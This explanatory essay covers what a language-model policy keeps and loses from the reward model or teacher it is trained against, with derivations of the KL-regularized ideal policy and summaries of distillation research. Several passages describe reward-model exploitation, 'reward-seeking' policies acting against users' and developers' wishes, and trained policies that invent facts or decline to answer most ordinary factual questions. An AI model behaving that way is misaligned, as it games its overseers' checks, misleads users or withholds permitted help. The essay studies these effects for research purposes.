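# What transfers and what is lost when reward judgments are distilled into a policy

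## Reward models, policies and the routes from one to the other

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text. It learns most of how to respond to people afterwards, in post-training, when developers need a way to tell it which of its answers are good. People can judge the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often train or prompt a second model to judge as people would. The second model scores the first model's answers, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well.

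Researchers disagree about what a policy acquires from the reward model used to train it. Some think training transfers the reward model's values more or less intact. Others think it amplifies the reward model's errors, and still others think it produces behavior that neither the designers nor the reward model specified.

### Policies, reward models and judges

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Seen this way, the model is a *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over complete answers for each prompt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine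 learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Training a policy moves probability from some answers to others.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers usually start from an existing language model, remove its output layer and attach a small "head" that produces the score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then train it on choices between two answers to the same prompt. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks two models who the president of South Africa is, and prefers the reply that names Cyril Ramaphosa and says its information may be out of date over the reply "Jacob Zuma".

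Nobody in this procedure writes down a score. The step from choices to scores usually goes through the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 82 percent of the time. Training widens the difference a little if the person chose A and narrows it if they chose B. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and the zero point is arbitrary.

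Like a reward model, a *judge* evaluates answers, but it is a general language model that developers ask to score or compare them, and it gives its verdict as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, train two kinds of judge, one that writes only "A" or "B" and one that reasons in writing before it chooses. Other developers give the judge a rubric. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge writes "True" or "False" for a criterion, and an answer that meets the criterion earns that criterion's weight as reward. A reward model's standards are entirely in its fitted parameters, while a judge's standards come partly from readable, editable instructions and partly from what it learned in its own training.

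### Distillation, and how far the word stretches

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The classic version relies on the teacher's output holding more information than a correct label. For a photograph of a wolf, the correct label is just "wolf", but a teacher might give 80 percent to "wolf", 19 percent to "husky" and 1 percent to everything else, which also shows that huskies look like wolves. A full set of probabilities or graded scores like this is called a *soft label*. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies the idea to text, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. A variant that takes less compute trains the student on answers the teacher has written.

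Distillation works in much the same way when the teacher is a reward model. A fixed network supplies the training signal, and a second network changes until its behavior reflects that signal. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) calls one such method distillation and cites the classic distillation papers as its inspiration.

The comparison is loose in one important respect. An ordinary teacher produces the same kind of output as its student, so the student can be trained to match it. A reward model can only evaluate an answer it is given; it cannot write one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an arithmetic example. A student that answers 21 learns from its low score that 21 is wrong, but it does not learn the right answer, or whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error.

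A low score also doesn't specify which tokens should gain probability. Song and Zheng explain that when an update pushes down one token, it raises the raw scores (logits) of the alternatives in proportion to how likely the student already found them. A much better token that the student almost never produces therefore gets almost no increase. So a score mostly selects among behaviors the student already shows occasionally, and the outcome depends on the student's starting repertoire as well as the teacher's judgment.

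### Four routes from judgment to behavior

In the simplest route, *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The model changes only when developers then fine-tune it to imitate the winning answers. It receives the text of good answers, which repairs some of the looseness just described, but not their scores, so it never learns by how much an answer won. A good answer must also appear among the N samples to be picked. If a model gives a top-scoring answer 2 percent of the time, 100 samples have a 13 percent chance of missing it, and 200 samples have a chance of just under 2 percent.

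*Reinforcement learning* uses the scores directly as the training signal. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, limits how far one update can move the policy and uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their training signals are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a judge's rubric score in this formula without modification. In the basic form of either algorithm,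 the policy receives one number for each answer.

Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy that maximizes its score without restraint can drift toward answers that exploit its flaws. The usual brake is a charge for moving away from the *reference model*, typically the model from which policy training starts. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the policy gives an answer with probability 0.20 and the reference model gives it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.14 from that answer's reward. A smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference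 model and so makes optimization stronger. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.005 and trains small policies for 600 steps with 512 answers at each step. That is about 307,000 answers in a single modest run, which helps explain why people do not score them.

The quantity in that example, β times the log of the probability ratio, can be read as the policy's score for an answer and is called its *implicit reward*. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r, and so fits the policy to comparisons as if it were a reward model. The formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty justifies this substitution. DPO needs no separate reward model when people have made the comparisons, but a reward model or judge can act as a teacher by supplying the verdicts instead. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments,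 the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a judge compares them in both orders, and DPO trains on the result.

From a DPO comparison, the student learns which of two answers won but not by how much. Fisch and colleagues keep the margin by using regression, which penalizes the squared difference between the reward model's score gap for a pair and the policy's implicit-reward gap for the same pair. With the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, DPO uses only the fact that A won, while regression trains the policy toward a gap of exactly 1.5. Methods of this family are used in industry. Huang and colleagues place the algorithms behind the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those that fit log-probability ratios to rewards with a squared loss.

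*On-policy distillation* gives the student far more information, because it provides feedback on every token. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes the probability of each token given the text before it. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. The teacher must be a language model, since a reward model that gives one score per answer has no token probabilities. A reward model's judgments can still reach the student indirectly, through a teacher trained on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training specialists in separate domains by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilling more than ten of them into one student. The distillation compares teacher and student over the entire vocabulary at each position, so the student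 also learns which tokens would have been better.

In on-policy distillation, learning from rewards is close to copying a teacher. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's log-probability for each token as a reward, which makes the teacher an implicit reward model. But when that teacher is a policy that was itself trained on rewards, the student copies what the teacher learned from them, along with any losses or distortions.

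### Two gaps, and a model that stands in for people

Two gaps separate what people want from what a trained policy does. The first is between people and the reward model. If the accurate answers that annotators chose were also long, the reward model may have learned to score length. The second is between the reward model and the policy, which may fail to produce what the reward model scores highly even where those scores are right. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a flawless reward. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, and construct a case where the reference model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward at every step while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, and recovery takes exponentially many steps, with or without a KL penalty.

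The two gaps also interact. Training can lead the policy to write answers unlike any in the comparisons, on which the reward model's errors may be much larger. Either gap could cause a policy to pad its answers, and the policy's behavior alone will not show which one did.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates errors in the reward model from the policy's failure to earn high reward, without paying for large numbers of human labels. The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This *gold* model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies by best-of-N or PPO. Because the gold model can score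 any answer, they could track both rewards throughout and see *overoptimization*, the stage where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The difference between gold and proxy scores stands in for the gap between people and the reward model, and it can be measured on every answer. How much proxy reward the policy earns is measured separately.

The drawback is that the gold model can also be wrong. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes for short stories, and it agrees with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, so their findings describe quality only as that model scores it. Wang and colleagues average two gold models and check them with judges from an unrelated model family, which agree with the gold verdict on about 86 percent of pairs. This check is useful because the gold models come from the same two families as the proxies whose errors they are supposed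 to reveal.

### What it would mean to preserve a teacher's values

In the weakest sense, a policy preserves the reward model's values if it ranks the same answers in the same order. To measure this, researchers take pairs of existing answers, order each pair by a quantity computed from the policy, such as its implicit reward, and count how often that order matches the reward model's.

A policy can also do well by writing answers to new prompts that the teacher scores highly. This differs from ranking answers correctly, since a policy that gave an excellent answer to each prompt would earn top scores even if it ordered all other answers at random. The reverse can also happen. Fisch and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting where no answer occurs in more than one training pair, a policy can satisfy DPO perfectly by ranking every pair correctly while placing nearly all its probability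 on answers that appear nowhere in the data.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy on held-out pairs can miss large differences between proxies. Two of their proxies, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model, were equally accurate on these pairs, at 79.8 percent. The researchers trained policies against each proxy, then asked the policies about some 300 studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist. Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Those trained on the Llama proxy did so in only 17 to 30 percent, but they also left between 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Each group had moved toward what its own proxy scored highly.

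In the most demanding sense of transfer, the policy pursues the same objective as the reward model. A reward model has no plans, so its "objective" can only mean the quality its scores are supposed to track, such as truthfulness. A policy shares that objective if it keeps choosing truthful answers in unfamiliar situations, including those where a false answer would score better. High reward during training is weak evidence for this, because it fits other dispositions equally well. The policy may have learned a habit of careful phrasing that happened to accompany true answers. Or it may have become *reward-seeking*, inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. All of these dispositions can produce the same text on the training prompts, so researchers have to construct cases where they lead to different answers.

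## What the ideal policy keeps of a reward model and what it drops

Perfect training would produce the policy with the highest possible reward after the KL penalty. A short formula gives this ideal policy exactly for any reward model, reference model and β. Real algorithms only approximate it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), PPO should come close when it runs nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model. The ideal policy still matters because reward training doesn't push a policy to learn anything that the ideal policy lacks.

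### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt x, and write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y. The quantity to maximize is

sum over y of π(y|x) × [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference model and the bracket holds an answer's reward minus its share of the penalty. Any number r equals β log exp(r/β), so the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

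−β × sum over y of π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the quantities in square brackets. The only obstacle is that those quantities do not add up to 1, as probabilities must. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

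The quantity to maximize then becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity.

Calculus leads to the same formula and makes it easier to see why the best policy mixes its answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero, which shows that at the optimum every answer has the same reward after its penalty. If one answer had a higher reward after its penalty than another, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the objective. An answer's penalty grows with its probability, so shifting probability stops helping once these penalized rewards are equal.

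### A worked example

Three possible answers to a prompt have the following reference probabilities and rewards.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the factors exp(r) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z = 2.15. Dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column. This policy's score, its reward minus the penalty, is 0.77, which equals log Z. The unchanged reference model would score 0.50. Always giving C would score −0.30, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30.

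Halving β squares the factors, to 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and C then gets about two thirds of the probability. Adding 5 to every reward does not change the probabilities. With β = 1, it multiplies both Z and each of the three products by about 148, so the increases cancel.

### The formula as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the ideal policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on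 the text being inoffensive.

On this reading, the penalty is part of the definition of the target, not only a protection against a faulty reward model. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even when the rewards are perfect and the search for good answers is exhaustive. They argue that nobody would want a language model like that. On their account, a developer can go wrong either by defining a bad target or by failing to reach a good one.

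The Bayesian reading becomes strained when β is small, because the algebra is still Bayesian but gives the reward model's score more weight than is sensible. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the equivalence with β explicit, in which β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as hearing the same verdict from two independent witnesses instead of one. At the β of 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used, a single reward model's score counts as much as the same verdict from two hundred independent witnesses would at β = 1.

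### Reading the rewards back from the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, so the differences between them are exactly the same as between the true rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) based DPO on this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The regression of Fisch and colleagues relies on the same cancellation.

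Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions have the same ideal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent reward functions includes one that is exactly the implicit reward of some policy, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. So the ideal policy keeps every difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, including its size.

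The ideal policy drops the absolute level of the scores. Suppose a judge's rubric treats any score below zero as unacceptable, and A, B and C score −10, −9 and −8. The ideal policy is the same as before and still gives C 34 percent of the time. Its probabilities don't show whether C is the least bad of three unacceptable answers or the best of three good ones. With a checker that marks answers 0 or 1, the policy equals the reference model on any prompt where every answer fails, and also on any prompt where every answer passes.

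The policy can keep a standard of acceptability if that standard is expressed as a comparison between answers. For example, if one of the answers is "I don't know", the policy keeps the difference in reward between it and another answer. This works only if the reference model gives "I don't know" some probability.

The policy drops the reward's zero point. In a Bradley-Terry reward model that point is arbitrary, so the policy loses nothing that people's choices had established. But a rubric or a correctness check has a meaningful zero, so dropping it loses information.

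Comparisons between prompts disappear for the same reason. A teacher may give the best answer to one prompt a 7 and the best answer to another a 2, but Z(x) rescales each prompt separately, so the policy doesn't keep that difference. The lost quantity, β log Z(x), is the highest reward any policy could achieve on that prompt after the penalty, and it could have been used to identify the prompts the model can handle well. Reinforcement learning often subtracts an estimate of it on purpose. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this makes the updates less noisy without changing the optimum. A developer who wants to know when to pass a question to a human expert therefore has a reason to keep the reward model after training.

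The ideal policy also drops the reasons behind a score. C may have scored 2 because it was accurate, polite, or some mixture of the two. Two reward models with different standards have the same ideal policy on any prompt where their score gaps agree. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to predict behavior on prompts outside training. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, and which standard it applies to a new one depends on how the network generalizes.

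### Which rewards a policy can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study the general problem of inferring rewards from behavior. For each kind of data, such as a policy or a set of comparisons, they work out which reward functions would have produced exactly that data. They assume unlimited data, so collecting more cannot remove any remaining ambiguity.

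A policy that takes only the best actions shows which actions are best in each situation, but not by how much. The ideal policy under a KL penalty takes every action, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the action's value, so it also shows the margins. (Skalse and colleagues use a bonus for randomness instead, which amounts to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives all options equal probability.) If β is known, such a policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change.

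*Potential shaping* is one way to change a reward without changing the ideal policy. It assigns a number to every situation and, ignoring discounting, adds the change in that number to the reward for each step. For a language model, the situation is the text so far. Over a complete answer, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the prompt, and Z(x) already leaves such an amount undetermined. The ideal policy therefore doesn't show where in an answer the reward came from. It is the same whether a teacher scores only the finished answer or gives the same total sentence by sentence.

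The other change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. It has no effect on a model that only writes text, since adding a token has one outcome. It does affect agents, which run programs or use websites and cannot be sure what will happen. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward model that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as one that gives 0.5 for trying, so both lead to the same ideal policy. In a setting where the action succeeds 90 percent of the time, the first model's average rises to 0.9 while the second's stays at 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result: wherever the odds of the outcomes change, a reward function can fit the training behavior perfectly and still have any average value in the new setting. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome as well as the action,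 which is natural for a reward model that checks whether a task succeeded.

The same logic applies to comparisons. Annotators' mistakes reveal the margins between answers if they are more frequent on close calls and follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. Without mistakes, the comparisons reveal only the order. Unanimous data can even be misleading. Fisch and colleagues note that if A beats B with certainty, the Bradley-Terry formula implies an infinite reward gap, so the ideal policy never gives B, however large β is.

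Working backward to the reward gaps requires knowing both β and the reference model. In the example, the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Someone who knows the reference model but guesses that β is 0.1 will get the order of the answers right but infer gaps of 0.1 where the true gaps are 1. Someone who knows β but assumes that the reference model gave all three answers equal probability will get the order wrong, inferring that B is the best answer, 0.1 ahead of C and 0.3 ahead of A.

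Inspecting the policy alone cannot expose the mistake. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that β log p(y|x), without a reference model, can represent any family of equivalent rewards. The same probabilities therefore fit one set of rewards perfectly when the reference model is included and another set perfectly when it is left out. If a company publishes only a model's final weights, outsiders cannot calculate what the reward model preferred.

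### What comes from the reference model

For two answers to the same prompt, the formula reduces to

log( π*(y1) / π*(y2) ) = log( π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws several consequences from this equation. If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for every value of β. If the reference model writes one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, and a checker gives both full marks, the ideal policy also writes it fifteen times as often, however strong the optimization.

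The ideal policy keeps the reference model's habits wherever the reward doesn't favor one answer over another. These habits could include a spelling convention, an often-used example, or a factual error that the reward model fails to detect. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability under the ideal policy, however high its reward.

When two answers have different rewards, β determines how much their reference probabilities affect which one is more likely under the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the β at which the two become equally likely by dividing the reward gap by the gap in log reference probability. For B and C in the example, it is 1 / log 3, or 0.91. Above that value, the policy gives more probability to B, which has the higher reference probability. Below it, the policy gives more to C, which has the higher reward. With β = 1, ordering the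 answers by their probability under the policy therefore puts B first, while ordering them by implicit reward correctly puts C first.

### Why a small β narrows the range of answers

Exact ties are rare when a neural network produces the scores. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.05. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 51 percent of the time. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives that answer 5 percent more often than the other. With β = 0.05 it gives it 2.7 times as often, and with β = 0.005 about 22,000 times as often. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, in which the factor exceeds 10^43. The ideal policy therefore keeps a variety of answers with nearly equal scores only if the gaps between those scores are small compared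 with β.

This explains why two papers that rely on the same formula seem to disagree. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping a model's answers diverse, while GX-Chen and colleagues put "designed to mode collapse" in their title (*mode collapse* means that a model gives only one or a few of the many good answers available). Korbak and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty, and the penalty clearly helps. GX-Chen and colleagues examine the optimum at the values of β that people use, where the penalty is often too weak to preserve much diversity. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects to the training objective itself, because a developer should rely more on preference data and less on the penalty as the data accumulate, but with no penalty the optimum is a model that always gives the same answer.

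*Verbalized Sampling* reports that human annotators systematically prefer familiar text, so a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score typical answers a little higher. Under the formula, the ideal policy amplifies this bias. If the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 times the log of the reference probability, and β is 0.005, the policy raises each reference probability to the third power before rescaling, so an answer that was twice as likely as another with otherwise equal reward becomes eight times as likely.

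GX-Chen and colleagues measured the narrowing by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and giving full reward for either. Across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers in all but one of the ordinary training runs. It was usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

The ideal-policy formula explains only part of this result. When rewards are equal, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's ratio, so it should still produce some 2s and should never settle on 2 alone. Random sampling can account for the rest. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) simulates two groups of answers with identical rewards and starting probabilities. Training on finite samples makes their probabilities diverge, and a group that falls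 below one expected sample per batch rarely recovers.

A model too limited to represent the ideal policy can also collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02, 99.6 percent of their strings were valid but had very little variety, even though other settings of the same models came much closer to the target distribution. The objective favors the collapsed solution because it penalizes invalid strings heavily and omitting valid ones only lightly.

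GX-Chen and colleagues found a milder effect with a learned reward model and open-ended prompts. GRPO raised the average reward of a small Qwen model from 10.9 to 14.8. The model's answers became more varied in wording, but their diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

Other training stages also narrow a model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. In the version trained to reason at length, imitation of text from two teacher models removed 62 percent of the original diversity of meaning, DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the version that answers directly, the losses were 38, 23 and 5 points. The reinforcement learning stage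 had no KL penalty, so its figures do not test the formula. But the results show that comparing a finished assistant with its base model can greatly overstate how much variety the rewards removed. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one programming benchmark, only 38 percent of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to design a remedy. They set a threshold for a good answer and adjust the rewards above it so that all good answers become equally likely in the ideal policy, including those the reference model rarely gives. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often without losing accuracy. But the adjustment erases the reward model's ranking of the answers above the threshold, so the policy can't learn that ranking.

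## How faithfully students copy teachers in ordinary distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible output rather than from one score per answer. The two networks can also have the same architecture, so a perfect copy is possible in principle. But students rarely match their teachers exactly, and some end up more accurate than their teachers.

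### Dark knowledge and temperature

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the standard argument for soft labels. The ratios between a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers reflect which things it treats as similar, such as wolves and huskies, and therefore how it generalizes to new images. Researchers call this information *dark knowledge*. A student that learns to reproduce the ratios can generalize in the same way.

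The difficulty is that these probabilities are often too small to affect training. In one of Hinton and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way around. Their solution is to soften the probabilities of both networks with a *temperature* T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)

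Here z_i is the network's logit, its raw score for answer i, and q_i is the resulting probability. T is normally 1, and a higher T evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher assigns the following logits to a picture of a 2.

| Digit | Logit | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.3% | 66.5% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67% | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.005% | 9.0% | 25.4% |

A student might also give the 2 a probability of 99.3 percent at T = 1 but divide the rest equally between 3 and 7. It has not learned that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Its KL divergence from the teacher is only 0.004 at T = 1 but 0.044 at T = 5, about ten times as large. After training, the student uses T = 1 again.

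At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits, including the very low ones, which may be mostly noise because the teacher's training barely constrained them. Hinton and colleagues found that students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Only the large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, so the smaller one had picked up some of the benefit of that training through the soft labels.

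The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student had not learned how often to answer 3, and the constant added to its score for that digit was far too low. Raising the constant by 3.5, the value that worked best on the test images, cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. With this change, the student recognized 98.6 percent of threes without having trained on one. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

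Soft labels can even carry facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a teacher memorize data points that were each randomly assigned one of three labels, then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for 60 percent of the points. The students got about half of the remaining labels right, while students trained on plain labels got about 30 percent, roughly chance. Soft labels can therefore give a student information that nobody meant to teach it. This also happens in subliminal learning, where a teacher's traits pass to a student through seemingly unrelated data.

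In a second experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained models to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They stopped some teachers after the teachers had memorized their training examples but before they had found the rule. At a temperature of 10, students with enough soft labels recovered all the memorized answers that had been withheld from them, but did just as badly as their teachers on new sums, despite training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as plain ones, students with enough data found the rule and overtook their teachers.

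### Students that do not match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity and generalization, two things that earlier work had often conflated. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, and generalization is how well the student does on new data. The paper measures fidelity with *top-1 agreement*, the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer, and *predictive KL*, the average KL divergence between their full probability distributions. Predictive KL therefore also reflects differences among the less likely answers.

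Accurate models agree with each other even when neither has learned from the other, so a student's agreement with its teacher has to be compared with a control. If one model is right 95 percent of the time and an unrelated model is right 75 percent of the time, they must agree on at least 70 percent of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and found that these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

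Distillation produced a close copy on an easy task. The researchers trained a small network on 200 MNIST digits, then trained an identical network on its outputs for hundreds of thousands of images. The two agreed on more than 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, they used a larger network, ResNet-56, as both teacher and student, and the student matched its teacher much less closely. Adding artificial images to the distillation data raised agreement, but it stayed below 80 percent. The student was at first more accurate than its teacher on the test images, but its accuracy fell toward the teacher's as it became a better copy.

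The researchers also used an ensemble as the teacher, averaging the predictions of three networks. The ensemble was considerably more accurate than any single network could become by training on the same data alone. More distillation data again raised the student's fidelity, and this time its accuracy rose slightly too.

Stanton and colleagues examined possible causes of low fidelity. Limited capacity could not be the main one, since students failed to match teachers of the same size. Fidelity was also low with a different type of network, on the much larger ImageNet collection, and in classifying film reviews. Better distillation data helped only a little. The best way of varying the training images reached 86 percent agreement with a five-network ensemble, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary crops and flips at a temperature of 4. Giving students images that the teacher had not been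 trained on did no better, at around 85 percent.

The main cause was optimization. Students often failed to match the teacher even on their training data, where agreement was just 60 percent with the heaviest image changes. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79 to 83 percent.

The student in that experiment could have matched the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. Stanton and colleagues started students at various points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way along settled on a poor solution, while those that started at least three eighths of the way along reached nearly 100 percent agreement with the teacher. Gradient descent therefore found the teacher's function only when the student started close to the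 teacher's final weights. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its training made no difference to agreement.

### When a better copy is a better model

Stanton and colleagues' results suggest that fidelity improves accuracy when the teacher has learned something the student could not learn from its own data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied this gap in knowledge by giving students less data than the teacher had. They trained students in pairs, one on the teacher's soft labels and one on the true labels of the same images. They also tested label smoothing, which gives every wrong answer the same small probability and so carries no dark knowledge. The results on CIFAR-100, with gains in percentage points, were as follows.

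| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

With a tenth of the data, distillation raised accuracy by 25 points, and replacing the soft labels with only the teacher's top answers reduced the benefit. Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the student trained on true labels did. Across several datasets and data fractions, this extra agreement correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy, although no student reached perfect fidelity. Copying the teacher gives a student with few examples indirect access to the data it lacks.

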